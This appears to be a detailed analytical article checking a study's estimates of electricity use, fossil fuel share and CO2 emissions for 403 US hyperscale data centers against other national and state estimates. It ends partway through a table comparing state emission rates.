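| Average share of servers in use | Peak power divided by average power | Highest possible u |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 0.59 |

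So this site would reach the study's central value only with about 80% of its servers in use. At 80% and 60%, jobs waited in long queues. At 40% the average wait was a little over half an hour, and at 20% no jobs waited. An operator that wanted short queues would therefore run the site well below u = 0.58.

This result is a reason to take the low scenario seriously, but it comes from a single simulated site with the workload of a research laboratory. A large cloud company runs many kinds of work and can fill quiet hours with non-urgent jobs. A site that trains one large model for months can keep nearly all its servers busy, as Newkirk and colleagues assume for their AI sites.

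The closest public measurements come from England. UK Power Networks, which runs the local electricity grids in London and the surrounding regions, publishes half-hourly readings from operational data centers, dating back to January 2023. It divides each site's metered power by the maximum that the site may import from the grid. Averaging those fractions over a year gives a measured counterpart of u for each site, with no assumptions about servers or cooling. According to Computer Weekly, the data contain almost 5.4 million rows and run to April 2026. They cover 12 sites connected at extra-high voltage, 60 at high voltage and 24 at low voltage.

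An average from these sites still could not simply replace 0.58 in the American calculation. The English data centers are much smaller. Computer Weekly separately identified 80 in the same area with a combined capacity of 798 MW, or about 10 MW each, a quarter of the average in the Harvard-led study. The 12 sites at extra-high voltage are probably the best comparison, because the largest data centers usually need the highest voltages. But the company has removed the sites' names and gives only the voltage level and its own estimate of the type of data center, so outsiders cannot tell which buildings a hyperscale company uses.

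The two calculations also define capacity differently. The English figure is the power a customer has reserved on the grid. Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, highlights the gap between the power data centers reserve and the power they use. The American figure is the capacity listed in Baxtel's database, which should correspond to the site's electrical equipment. If a company installs equipment for 50 MW but reserves only 40 MW until it has more tenants, an average draw of 25 MW is 63% of the reserved power but 50% of the installed capacity. Anyone applying a measured percentage to the American sites would first need to know which kind of capacity Baxtel had recorded for them.

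### Can anyone validate the total?

Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who studies the electricity use of AI and cryptocurrencies, told New Scientist that the study's results cannot really be validated but that they fit with international estimates.

He is right about validation in the strict sense, which would require meter readings, or at least reliable annual totals, for a good number of the 403 sites. The team had none. The PUE check compares one model with another. The team's tests of location, floor area and missing capacities all concern the figures that u is multiplied by. Even if all those tests succeeded, an error in u could still put the total off by a fifth.

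The fit with international estimates suggests that the general scale is right, but it can't establish the value of u either. The team arrived at its coverage estimate of 56 to 82% by comparing its totals with about 120 TWh for all US hyperscale sites, a figure it derives from the International Energy Agency. The lower percentage corresponds to u = 0.48 and the higher to u = 0.70. Since nobody knows what share of the country's hyperscale capacity is in the sample, either percentage could be correct.

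Dominici accepts that the load is unknown and says this is why the team presented a range. She adds that the team deliberately did not rely on the companies' own sustainability reports. That choice keeps the estimate independent of the industry, but it also excludes one of the few outside sources that might have narrowed the range. A critic who thinks 0.50 is more realistic than 0.58 can rerun the team's public code and get about 70 TWh, but would have no better way than the team to find out which value is right.

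## How 82 terawatt-hours compares with other estimates, states and countries

Nobody else has published an estimate for the same 403 sites. The closest comparisons are national totals for all data centers and one figure for a different list of hyperscale sites. Researchers produce these figures by counting either servers or buildings. They call both methods "bottom-up" because each adds up many small parts instead of starting from national electricity statistics.

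### Counting servers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy supports, counts servers. Its latest edition is *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The team buys sales data from market research firms, works out how many machines of each type are still switched on, and multiplies each type by its average power draw. It then multiplies the result by PUE to add cooling and other overhead:

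electricity = (number of machines × average power × hours) × PUE

A million servers averaging 400 watts, in buildings with a PUE of 1.3, would use about 4.6 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity.

This method needs no list of buildings, so it can't leave any out. But it depends on sales figures that the research firms keep revising. The new edition lowers the estimates for earlier years, mainly because the firms cut their figures for AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024 and the laboratory changed its assumptions about servers that answer users' requests. The sales data also count every custom AI chip, such as Google's, as being in the United States, although Google runs some of its chips in Asia and Europe.

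The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses a method that Smith and colleagues call broadly consistent with their own. Its 2025 report, as reposted by REglobal, estimates that US data centers used about 180 TWh in 2024. The newest edition, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), estimates worldwide use at 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. If US use grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 210 TWh in 2025.

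### Counting buildings

Nicholas Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds up electricity use site by site, as the Harvard-led team does. His *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026) uses an S&P Global database of about 2,800 operating sites. For each site, he multiplies the power of the computing equipment by the site's PUE, the hours in a year and a load factor of 55%, which he chose on S&P's guidance. The total for 2025 is 251 TWh. About 51 TWh of that is cryptocurrency mining, leaving roughly 200 TWh to compare with Berkeley's figure. Raising the load factor to 75% increases the total, including mining, to 343 TWh.

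*The Regional Climate Divide of Data Centers* (Gröger and Behrens, 2026), a study for Greenpeace by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, estimates that US data centers consumed 247 TWh in 2025. The study scaled its results to match the IEA's world total of 485 TWh, so its US figure is not independent of the IEA's work. Only the division among countries comes from the study's own data, a BloombergNEF list of about 6,700 data centers worldwide. It assigns 51% of the world's consumption to the United States, while the IEA's own figures for 2024 imply about 43%. The list would produce such a difference if it were more complete for the United States than for other countries, and Gröger and Behrens suspect that it includes only about half of Germany's data centers.

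| Estimate | Period | What it covers | TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | May 2024 to April 2025 | 403 hyperscale sites | 82 |
| Muller | 2025 | 432 hyperscale sites | 103 |
| IEA | 2024 | All US data centers | about 180 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | All US data centers, no cryptocurrency | 192 |
| Gröger and Behrens | 2025 | All US data centers, scaled to the IEA's world total | 247 |
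| Muller | 2025 | About 2,800 US sites, including cryptocurrency | 251 |

The percentages in these studies are harder to compare than the terawatt-hours because the researchers divide by different national totals. The Harvard-led team's 1.8% implies that the country uses about 4,500 TWh a year, while Berkeley's 4.7% implies about 4,100. Official figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* put demand at a record 4,195 TWh in 2025. 82 TWh is about 2.0% of either of the lower totals. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the utility industry's research institute, EPRI, estimates that all data centers use 4% to 5% of US electricity, or about 170 to 210 TWh.

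### Why Muller's hyperscale figure is higher

The most direct comparison is Muller's estimate of 103 TWh for 432 hyperscale sites, which is a quarter higher than 82 TWh. He assumes a lower load (0.55 instead of 0.58) and has only 7% more sites, so the difference must come from the capacity figures. Working backward from his total gives an average of about 49 MW per site with cooling included, compared with 39.9 MW in the Harvard-led study.

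Growth may explain part of this gap, because Muller's list describes the third quarter of 2025 and new sites tend to be large. The two databases may also measure different things. S&P lists the power of the computing equipment, and Muller multiplies it by PUE to add cooling. Guidi and colleagues assume that Baxtel's figures already include cooling. However, Gröger and Behrens write that a data center's size is usually measured by the connected load of its computing equipment, and Smith and colleagues define power capacity as what a site can supply to its servers and other computing equipment.

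If Baxtel's figures leave out cooling, multiplying by 1.29, the average PUE in the team's own check, would raise 82 TWh to about 106 TWh, above the top of the published range. A PUE of 1.24 would close the whole per-site gap between the two studies. That could be a coincidence, and the team included a Baxtel employee who could have told them what the figures meant. But the question of whether the figures include cooling matters more than most of the uncertainties the preprint tests, and Baxtel could easily answer it.

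Another of Berkeley's figures suggests a lower total. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of the grid capacity they request, though they warn that the evidence is limited. If Baxtel's megawatts are closer to requested capacity, the 403 sites used about 70 TWh.

### What share of hyperscale electricity the study covers

Guidi and colleagues estimate that the 403 data centers in their study account for 56 to 82% of the electricity used by all US hyperscale sites, with 68% in the central scenario. They assume that all hyperscale sites together use 120 TWh, which is 60% of the roughly 200 TWh used by all US data centers in 2024.

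Both the 200 TWh total and the 60% hyperscale share are open to question. The study attributes the 200 TWh to the IEA, but the IEA's text gives about 180 TWh. With the same 60% share, hyperscale sites would use 108 TWh, and the sample would cover 63 to 91% of that.

The source of the 60% is less clear. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives around 60% as the average share of a modern data center's electricity that goes to its servers, which is a different measure. The team may have taken its 60% from another part of the IEA's work, but it doesn't explain how it got the figure.

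This share depends heavily on how hyperscale is defined. In Muller's breakdown, the sites S&P classifies as hyperscale use 51% of the electricity, excluding cryptocurrency. Wholesale sites, which rent out large blocks of space and which S&P counts separately, use another 59 TWh. Some of their tenants are cloud companies, so the Harvard-led team would count some of these buildings as hyperscale. Adding all the wholesale sites would raise the hyperscale share to 81%, or 162 TWh, and the study's 82 TWh would cover only half of that. The site counts also differ, with Baxtel listing 675 hyperscale data centers and S&P 432.

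### Why agreement between the estimates is weak confirmation

All these figures are of the same order of magnitude, so a gross error in the 82 TWh total is unlikely. A total of 300 TWh for the 403 sites, for example, would have exceeded every estimate for the whole industry. But the estimates share too many inputs for their agreement to confirm the total more precisely.

The most important input the two estimates share is Berkeley's server data, which the team's load coefficients depend on. Alex Newkirk, who led the modeling behind the 0.58 figure, is also an author of the new Berkeley report. If hyperscale servers were busy 60% of the time instead of 48.8%, their average draw would rise from 66.3% to 73.7% of the maximum. The building-based estimate would rise by about 11%, from 82 to 91 TWh, and the part of Berkeley's total that comes from the same servers would rise in the same proportion.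 The original estimates would therefore have agreed even though both were too low.

Some of the estimates also share sources in less obvious ways. S&P Global, whose site list Muller uses, also supplied data for the Berkeley report. The Öko-Institut's total is the IEA's, and the Harvard-led team used IEA figures to estimate its own coverage.

The Harvard-led team's 2024 preprint on data centers of all sizes estimated 193 TWh, almost exactly Berkeley's 192 TWh, because two errors canceled out. The preprint left out about a fifth of US facilities but assumed too high a load, 0.75. With a load of 0.58, the same list of facilities gives 149 TWh.

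The numbers of servers sold and the capacities of the buildings are the only independent parts. A useful test would be to check whether the servers that hyperscale companies bought would fit within the megawatts Baxtel lists for those companies, but none of these studies does this.

### Growth since 2018

The last peer-reviewed estimate for US hyperscale sites was 22.85 TWh for 2018, from a 2021 paper by Siddik, Shehabi and Marston. The new study's central figure of 82 TWh is 3.6 times as high, and its scenarios range from 3.0 to 4.3 times as high. The central figure implies growth of about 22% a year over a little more than six years.

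Growth on this scale is plausible. The IEA found that electricity use by all US data centers grew by around 12% a year between 2015 and 2024, and use by hyperscale sites probably grew faster because companies moved work from their own server rooms to the cloud. Guidi and colleagues similarly attribute the increase to larger sites displacing smaller, less efficient ones.

But the 3.6 ratio compares two samples, and neither team followed the same buildings over time. Siddik and his co-authors used a different list and estimated electricity from floor space instead of megawatts. If their list was complete and the new sample covers 68% of hyperscale use, electricity use grew about 5.3-fold. If their list covered only half of the 2018 total, it grew about 2.6-fold. Electricity use clearly rose a great deal, but the two studies aren't enough to establish the rate.

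### Electricity use by state

The preprint gives figures for the ten states with the highest emissions. Muller's estimates, which cover data centers of every type, help show which states the sample may underrepresent.

| State | Hyperscale sites in the study | Their electricity (TWh) | All data centers in 2025, Muller (TWh) | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 142 | 21.0 | 46.4 | 45% |
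| Oregon | 56 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 60% |
| Ohio | 38 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 67% |
| Iowa | 26 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 74% |
| Texas | 22 | 4.6 | 36.2 | 13% |
| Nebraska | 8 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 69% |
| Arizona | 12 | 3.2 | 13.6 | 24% |
| Oklahoma | 8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 91% |
| Illinois | 8 | 2.3 | 10.7 | 21% |
| Wyoming | 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 55% |

Virginia has 35% of the sites, but they use 26% of the electricity because they are smaller than average. Iowa has 6% of the sites, and they use 9% of the electricity.

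Muller ranks Texas second in the country, with nearly eight times the consumption that the Harvard-led team found there. Cryptocurrency mines, smaller data centers and the later date of Muller's estimate account for some of the difference, but Muller does not break down each state's total by type of facility. If many of Baxtel's missing records are in Texas, the four leading states are less dominant nationally than Guidi and colleagues suppose. Records may also be missing for Georgia, where Muller estimates 13.7 TWh, slightly more than in Ohio, but which is not in the preprint's top ten.

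Hyperscale data centers account for 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states, according to *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026), an article for the environmental news site Grist. Aldern divided the study's estimate for each state by the electricity that utilities sold there in 2024, as reported to the US Energy Information Administration. The shares were 18.6% in Oregon, 15.5% in Virginia and 13.1% in Iowa, according to Fortune's reprint, *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). Nebraska's estimated 3.5 TWh would also reach 10% if its utilities sold no more than 35 TWh.

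Like the national total, these percentages depend on the load coefficient. Across the study's scenarios, Oregon's share ranges from about 15 to 22%, Virginia's from 13 to 19% and Iowa's from 11 to 16%. The periods also differ slightly, because the study runs through April 2025 and the sales figures end in December 2024.

Aldern thinks the shares probably understate data centers' electricity use, because the team included only hyperscale sites that it could verify. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. That figure can't show how many hyperscale sites the team missed, because it includes smaller data centers, is for a later year, and covers one company's customers instead of the whole state.

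Oregon allows a better check because it has a statewide estimate. The consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia put all data centers at about 23% of the state's electricity use in 2025. Aldern's percentage implies that Oregon's utilities sold about 59 TWh in 2024, so 23% would be roughly 14 TWh. The study's 11 TWh for hyperscale sites fits within that, leaving about 3 TWh for smaller data centers, missing sites and growth. Muller's 18.2 TWh would be about 31% of 2024 sales, which looks too high. At least in Oregon, the lower of the two building counts is easier to reconcile with the statewide estimate.

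### Michigan and other popular comparisons

Many news reports compared the 403 sites' electricity use with Michigan's. McRae (2026), in *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*, writes that they used as much as the state. Udinmwen (2026), in *So much for green AI*, goes further in a summary line that describes the sites as "burning more power than Michigan".

In the preprint, Guidi and colleagues compare the data centers' electricity use to that of Michigan, Indiana and Tennessee, which they put at about 100 TWh each. The comparison fits the study's highest scenario, 99 TWh, but the central estimate of 82 TWh is about 18% below the figure for each state. To use more than 100 TWh, the data centers would have to run at over 71% of capacity on average, which is higher than in any of the study's scenarios.

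The 403 data centers use 82 TWh of electricity, which is more than Oregon's utilities sell to all their customers and about 60% of what Virginia's utilities sell. It is a third of California's consumption and about a sixth of Texas's.

The study measured only electricity, but Kobie's headline, "more energy than Denmark", compares the sites with a country's total energy use, which includes motor fuel and heating. Gröger and Behrens describe the 485 TWh used by the world's data centers as similar to Germany's electricity demand. By that comparison, the 403 American sites use about a sixth as much electricity as Germany. They estimate that all of Europe's data centers use 86 TWh, slightly more than the 403 sites, although the European figure is probably an undercount.

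Reports also differ on how many homes 82 TWh is equivalent to. The Associated Press puts it at nearly 7 million, while Aldern's figure of nearly 8 million implies lower use per home, a little over 10,000 kWh a year.

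## Which power plants supply a data center: the 54% fossil share

The team estimated that the 403 sites used 82 TWh of electricity, then had to decide which power plants to credit with generating it. Nobody can trace power through a shared grid to one building, so the fossil share depends on the accounting rule used to match plants to data centers.

### The generation-share rule

Written as formulas, the rule that Guidi and colleagues use in the June preprint is:

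plant's share = plant's annual generation / annual generation of all plants in the territory

electricity assigned to the plant = plant's share × annual consumption of the territory's data centers

Suppose a territory has three plants, and its data centers use 1 TWh a year:

| Plant | Annual generation (TWh) | Share | Assigned to the data centers (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2 | 20% | 0.2 |
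| Gas | 5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Total | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |

The data centers' fossil share is 70%. A bakery in the same territory would also get 70%, because the rule applies equally to every customer. If the territory trades no power with its neighbors and every customer uses the rule, the assigned amounts add up to what the plants generated, and no output is counted twice.

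A data center's power mix depends only on its territory, so the national fossil share of 54% is an average of the territories' fossil shares, weighted by how much electricity the data centers use in each.

Guidi and colleagues count 4,819 plant records, which cover the plants in the relevant territories that reported generating electricity in 2023, however far they are from a data center. They got that number from an accounting rule, without tracing any power, although they write in the preprint that they "pinpointed" the plants supplying the data centers.

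### The mix for the 403 sites

According to Dominici, the published study found that fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the data centers' electricity, mainly natural gas (38%) and coal (15%). The preprint gives the same shares to one decimal place, along with 20.9% for nuclear power and 25.3% for renewables. Of the 82 TWh total, fossil plants supplied about 44 TWh, nuclear plants 17 TWh and renewable sources 21 TWh.

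PJM affects these numbers the most because the sites in its territory use 37.5 TWh, or 46% of the total. Its mix is 60.0% fossil, 33.1% nuclear and 6.8% renewable. Subtracting PJM's part from the national figures leaves a mix of about 49% fossil, 11% nuclear and 41% renewable for all the other sites. Most of the nuclear electricity in the total therefore comes from inside PJM, while most of the renewable electricity comes from outside it. The national fossil average of 54% is not a good estimate for either group.

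The Tennessee Valley Authority, which serves Tennessee and parts of neighboring states, also gets much of its electricity from nuclear power. Its mix is 47.6% fossil, 41.7% nuclear and 10.7% renewable, but the data centers there use only 2.9 TWh.

### Is 54% high?

Dominici writes that the team was surprised by the 54%. It is, however, lower than the share for the country as a whole. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes official generation figures by fuel. Combining the annual totals in EIA's *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024* with the figures for January to April in EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2025) gives the national mix for the study's own twelve months:

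| Source | 403 sites | Sites in PJM | Sites outside PJM | All US generation, May 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 38.2% | 45.5% | 32% | 42.4% |
| Coal | 15.2% | 13.8% | 16% | 16.0% |
| All fossil fuels | 53.9% | 60.0% | 49% | 59.0% |
| Nuclear | 20.9% | 33.1% | 11% | 17.9% |
| Renewables | 25.3% | 6.8% | 41% | 23.1% |

The data centers' fossil share is about 5 percentage points below the national share. The two shares come from different years, since the study's percentages are based on 2023 plant data. But the national share only fell from 59.1% in 2024 to 58.2% in 2025, so the difference in years probably doesn't explain the gap.

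Gas accounts for most of the gap between the sites' fossil share and the national one. The sites' shares of nuclear and renewable power are somewhat above the national shares, and their coal share is slightly below. This helps explain Dominici's statement that about a quarter of the demand was in grid regions dirtier than the national average. PJM has 46% of the demand, so it can't be one of those regions, even though its fossil share is a percentage point above the country's. Coal supplies a smaller share of PJM's power than of the country's, and coal plants emit far more CO2 per unit of electricity than gas plants.

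The 54% figure therefore supports the claim that data centers run largely on fossil fuels, but not that they use dirtier power than other US electricity users. Udinmwen makes a different mistake by writing in a summary line that coal is "supplying 15% of the surge". The 15% is coal's share of all the electricity assigned to the sites, not just of the growth in demand. The study does not estimate which plants met that growth, and their mix may differ from the average.

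### Do companies choose sites by fuel?

*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Cities*, compares the number of data centers of all types in 910 US cities with local conditions. Generating capacity was the strongest predictor. With other factors held constant, a city one standard deviation above average in capacity had about 3.8 times as many data centers, compared with about 2.1 times for employment in information technology and 1.6 times for broadband quality. The paper suggests that companies seek neither cheap coal power nor clean power, either of which should make the power mix of the 403 hyperscale sites differ sharply from the national one.

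Cities with more retired coal plants also had more data centers, but the effect was small. Each standard deviation increase in retired plants was associated with about 1.2 times as many data centers. The researchers attribute this to the infrastructure in such places rather than to a preference for coal. They found no meaningful relationship between a state's rank by share of coal or renewable power and the number or size of its data centers.

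This is consistent with a fossil share within a few points of the national one. It also suggests that the remaining gap has more to do with the locations of a few large clusters, such as the one in Virginia, than with any industry-wide policy. But the study counts small data centers equally with large ones, and hyperscale companies may choose their sites differently from other operators.

### Oregon: which grid is a site on?

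The generation-share rule is weakest where neighboring territories have very different power plants. Oregon is the main example. The preprint places 6.2 TWh of data center demand in the territory of the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power mainly from dams in the Columbia River basin. It places another 6.5 TWh in the western territory of PacifiCorp, a utility with coal and gas plants. Both territories extend beyond Oregon, so their combined demand exceeds the state's 11 TWh.

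Two identical buildings a few miles apart can therefore get very different mixes of power plants if a territory boundary runs between them. The team assigned each site to a territory using maps from WattTime, a nonprofit that tracks emissions. But a building's territory depends on which utility serves it, so the maps may misplace some sites where utilities' service areas interlock.

If PacifiCorp's western plants were all fossil and Bonneville had no fossil generation, moving all 6.5 TWh from PacifiCorp to Bonneville would lower the national fossil share by 8 points, to 46%. The real difference between the two is smaller, and a mapping error would affect only some of the sites, so a shift of a point or two is more plausible. However, the assignment of sites to territories could determine Oregon's own mix.

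### Power that crosses a boundary

The formula includes only plants inside the territory, so it leaves out imported electricity. Suppose a territory's dams generate 4 TWh, and its utilities buy another 6 TWh from a neighbor that burns only coal. The formula assigns every data center there 100% hydropower, although coal supplies 60% of the electricity used in the territory. The formula can also overstate the fossil share when a territory with many fossil plants imports hydropower.

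A fuller calculation would add imported electricity to each territory's supply, using the fuel mix of the territory that sold it. Guidi and colleagues do not do this in the preprint or list imports among its limitations.

The problem is smaller in large territories, because much of the trade takes place inside them. Virginia gets a good deal of its electricity from other states, but the rule includes those plants because it pools all plants in PJM. PJM and the three other large grid regions in the preprint, which cover much of the Midwest, the Great Plains and Texas, account for 71% of the sites' demand. Even if 5% of PJM's supply were imported, all of it from fossil plants, PJM's fossil share would rise only from 60% to 62%, and the national share by about one point. Imports could change the results most in the smaller territories of the West, including the two in the Northwest.

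### Dvorkin's criticism: limits on the network

Yury Dvorkin, who studies power systems at Johns Hopkins University, told New Scientist that the analysis is coarse because it omits network constraints. These are mainly limits on how much power each transmission line can carry. When a line reaches its limit, grid operators have to turn down cheaper plants on one side and run more expensive ones on the other.

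Suppose most of a territory's generation is in the west, but a group of data centers in the east draws 300 MW, and the lines from the west can carry only 100 MW more. Plants in the east must then supply at least 200 MW, but the rule would still assign most of the data centers' electricity to western plants.

This is a realistic concern in PJM, whose territory stretches from northern Illinois to the Atlantic coast. The rule assigns a data center in Virginia the same portion of an Illinois plant's output as a data center next to that plant. The rule may therefore work poorly in PJM because the territory is too big, and in some western territories because they are too small.

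Dvorkin is right that the method leaves this out, but the error could go in either direction, depending on which plants are on the data centers' side of a full transmission line. If they are mostly gas plants, the 54% estimate is too low. If they include large nuclear plants, it may be too high. A 10-point error in PJM's fossil share would move the estimate by 4.6 points, to about 49% or 59%. For the data centers to match the national fossil share of 59%, PJM's share would have to be about 71% instead of 60%.

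A network model could show which plants ran each hour because of line limits. It would need data on individual lines and the demand at each connection point. It still couldn't trace power to one building, so its user would need a rule for dividing the plants' output among the customers on the same side of a full line. Dvorkin's objection is therefore most serious for single sites and parts of a territory, and less so for the national average.

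### A site beside a nuclear plant

The study assigns a data center next to a nuclear plant in PJM the same 60% fossil mix as any other site there, even though most of the data center's power probably flows from that plant.

The rule is easier to defend if the nuclear plant and the data center are both connected to the public grid. The plant was serving other customers before the data center arrived, and crediting all its output to the data center would leave those customers with a higher fossil share. A typical 40 MW site uses 0.20 TWh a year. Counting all of it as nuclear would move about 0.12 TWh of fossil electricity from the data center to PJM's other customers, without changing what the power plants burned.

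The grid's average mix doesn't apply to behind-the-meter generation, which is power made at the customer's own site instead of drawn from the grid. A data center may get nuclear power from a reactor over a private line, or burn gas in its own turbines, in which case the fossil share of that power is 100%. Guidi and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not fully represent behind-the-meter generation, but they mostly discuss the renewable power this could miss. They don't consider that missing private gas plants would cause an error in the opposite direction.

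### Older plant data and yearly averages

The preprint matches demand from May 2024 to April 2025 with power plants' output in 2023, the latest year in eGRID when the team revised the paper. Using 2022 data instead raises the estimate of total emissions by only about 3%, so the age of the data matters less than the questions about territories and imports.

The split between coal and gas can change faster than the total fossil share. According to the EIA, US coal plants generated 23% more electricity in January to April 2025 than in the same months of 2024, while gas generation fell by 3.5%. Coal's share of the total rose from 14.6% to 17.2%, but the combined fossil share barely changed, from 55.9% to 55.5%. The study's 54% fossil share is therefore probably more reliable than its separate figures for coal and gas.

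The team also left out generators below 25 MW, for which it says plant-level figures are unavailable. It argues that this has little effect nationally because solar installations below 1 MW, such as rooftop panels, produced only about 2% of US electricity in 2024. But the 2% doesn't include plants between 1 and 25 MW, which the team also left out. If the solar below 1 MW were spread evenly across the country, adding it alone would lower the sites' fossil share from 53.9% to about 53%. The national share would fall by a similar amount, to about 58%, and would still be higher than the sites' share.

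Finally, the rule uses yearly averages, although the mix changes by season and by hour. EIA's data allow a rough test of the seasonal effect. Fossil plants supplied 60.6% of US electricity from May to December 2024 and 55.5% from January to April 2025. A customer drawing constant power through both periods would have had a fossil share of 58.9%, almost the same as the 59.0% for all US electricity.

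The time of day could matter a little more. Suppose a region generates 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh) during the day, including 2 GWh from solar, and 8 GWh at night, so solar makes up 10% of its electricity. A data center that uses power at a constant rate takes half its electricity during the day, when solar is 17% of supply, so its solar share is about 8%. The yearly average would slightly overstate that share. Large solar plants produced 5.6% of US electricity in the study period, so an error of the same proportion would be about one percentage point.

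Guidi and colleagues also write that because cooling uses more power in hot hours, yearly averages could be too high or too low, depending on which plants run in those hours. Finding the direction of the error would require hourly records of each site's demand.

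## How much carbon dioxide: 25.7 million tons, and why the preprint said 45

The emissions total is the sites' electricity use multiplied by its carbon intensity, the CO2 that power plants emit per kilowatt-hour. Dominici does not state the published study's carbon intensity, but it follows from the published emissions and the unrounded electricity total in the preprint:

25.7 million metric tons / 81.8 TWh = 314 g/kWh

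The fuel mix leads to almost the same number. Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and gas plants roughly 420 g. Nuclear plants, dams, wind farms and solar farms burn no fuel, so they add nothing. Coal supplies 15.2% of the sites' electricity and gas 38.2%:

0.152 × 1,000 + 0.382 × 420 = 152 + 160 = 312 g/kWh

Coal therefore causes about half the emissions while supplying less than a sixth of the electricity.

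The two plant rates are round numbers, but they fit official data. Applied to the national fuel mix for the study's twelve months (16.0% coal and 42.4% gas), they give an average of 338 g/kWh. The eGRID average for the US in 2024, cited in Climatiq's *Emission Factor* (2026), was 341 g/kWh, including small amounts of other greenhouse gases.

### The higher figure in June

In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues estimated much higher emissions for the same sites and the same electricity use.

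| | June preprint | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 403 | 403 |
| Electricity, central scenario | 82 TWh | 82 TWh |
| Fossil share | 54% | about 54% |
| CO2, central scenario | 45 Mt | 25.7 Mt |
| CO2, range | 37 to 54 Mt | 21 to 31 Mt |
| Carbon intensity | 545 g/kWh | about 314 g/kWh (calculated) |
| Share of demand in regions dirtier than the US average | 90% | about a quarter |

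In the February draft, Guidi and colleagues estimated emissions at more than 52 Mt. By June, the lower load coefficient had reduced the estimate to 46.0 Mt, and switching from 2022 to 2023 power plant data had reduced it further to 44.6 Mt, which the team rounded to 45. Neither change can explain the later drop of 42%, because the electricity total stayed the same and newer plant data had made little difference.

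The June figure also conflicts with the preprint's fuel mix. If fossil plants supplied 53.9% of the electricity and emissions averaged 545 g/kWh across all of the electricity, those plants must have emitted 545 / 0.539, or about 1,010 g/kWh. That is the rate of a coal plant, but gas plants produced 71% of the fossil electricity.

### Two kinds of carbon intensity

The likely explanation is that the team used the wrong kind of regional rate. EPA's *eGRID2023 technical guide* (2025) defines two rates with the same emissions on top and different amounts of electricity underneath:

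total output rate = CO2 emissions / all electricity generated

combustion output rate = CO2 emissions / electricity generated by burning fuel

The second leaves out electricity from nuclear, hydro, geothermal, solar and wind plants. It measures how dirty a region's fuel-burning plants are, but not how much of the region's electricity they supply.

In the earlier example territory, coal plants generate 2 TWh a year, gas plants 5 TWh and nuclear plants 3 TWh. At the plant rates above, coal emits 2.0 Mt and gas 2.1 Mt, for a total of 4.1 Mt. The total output rate is 4.1 Mt / 10 TWh, or 410 g/kWh. The combustion rate is 4.1 Mt / 7 TWh, or about 586 g/kWh. Multiplying the combustion rate by all 10 TWh would give 5.9 Mt, 1.8 Mt more than the plants emitted.

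Guidi and colleagues seem to have done this in June. When they compare the 2022 and 2023 plant data, they give PJM's "combustion CI" (carbon intensity) as 536 g/kWh. Elsewhere in the preprint, they use about 535 g/kWh as the intensity of all the electricity that data centers in PJM consume. PJM's fossil share is 60.0%, so the conversion is simple if the small contribution from biomass is ignored:

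535 × 0.60 = 321 g/kWh

PJM's fuel mix supports the lower number. PJM gets 13.8% of its electricity from coal and 45.5% from gas, which works out to about 329 g/kWh at the same plant emission rates. For PJM's overall average to be 535 g/kWh, its fossil plants would have to emit about 890 g/kWh, even though three quarters of their output comes from gas, which emits less CO2 per kWh than coal.

This explanation is an inference, because Dominici gives the new total without mentioning the old one or explaining the change. The preprint's formula is correct, since it weights every plant by its share of all generation and would count a nuclear plant at zero, so the mistake was probably in the data processing. A nuclear plant generates nothing by combustion and so has no combustion rate. A program that skipped plants with a missing rate would average only the plants that burn fuel. Comparing the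 June and November versions of the team's code could confirm this.

Other explanations fit less well. Confusing metric and short tons would change the total by only 10%. Subtracting the clean power that companies buy could lower emissions a lot, but it would also lower the fossil share, which stayed at 54%. Dominici also says the team still used the mix of power plants on each regional grid.

Multiplying the preprint's national intensity by the national fossil share, 545 × 0.539, gives 294 g/kWh and 24.0 Mt, which is 1.7 Mt less than the published 25.7 Mt. This difference does not necessarily count against the inference, because the conversion only works region by region. Regions with dirtier fossil plants may also get a larger share of their electricity from them. Suppose two regions have equal demand. One gets 90% of its electricity from fossil plants that emit 700 g/kWh, and the other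 gets 10% from fossil plants that emit 400 g/kWh. The true average is (630 + 40) / 2, or 335 g/kWh, but multiplying the average rate of 550 by the average share of 50% gives only 275. A similar pattern among the real regions would account for the 1.7 Mt difference.

### A check with EPA's regional averages

EPA's own averages provide a separate test. For emissions from electricity use, EPA recommends the total output rates for its 27 "subregions". It considered balancing authorities generally too small and reliability regions too big, so it drew subregions of intermediate size, with boundaries chosen to limit how much electricity crosses them.

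The table applies the rates in EPA's *Summary Data* (2025), converted from pounds per megawatt-hour, to the preprint's electricity figures for the ten states with the highest emissions. For simplicity, it uses a single subregion's rate for each state.

| State | Electricity (TWh) | Preprint intensity (g/kWh) | EPA subregion average (g/kWh) | CO2 in preprint (Mt) | CO2 at EPA's rate (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
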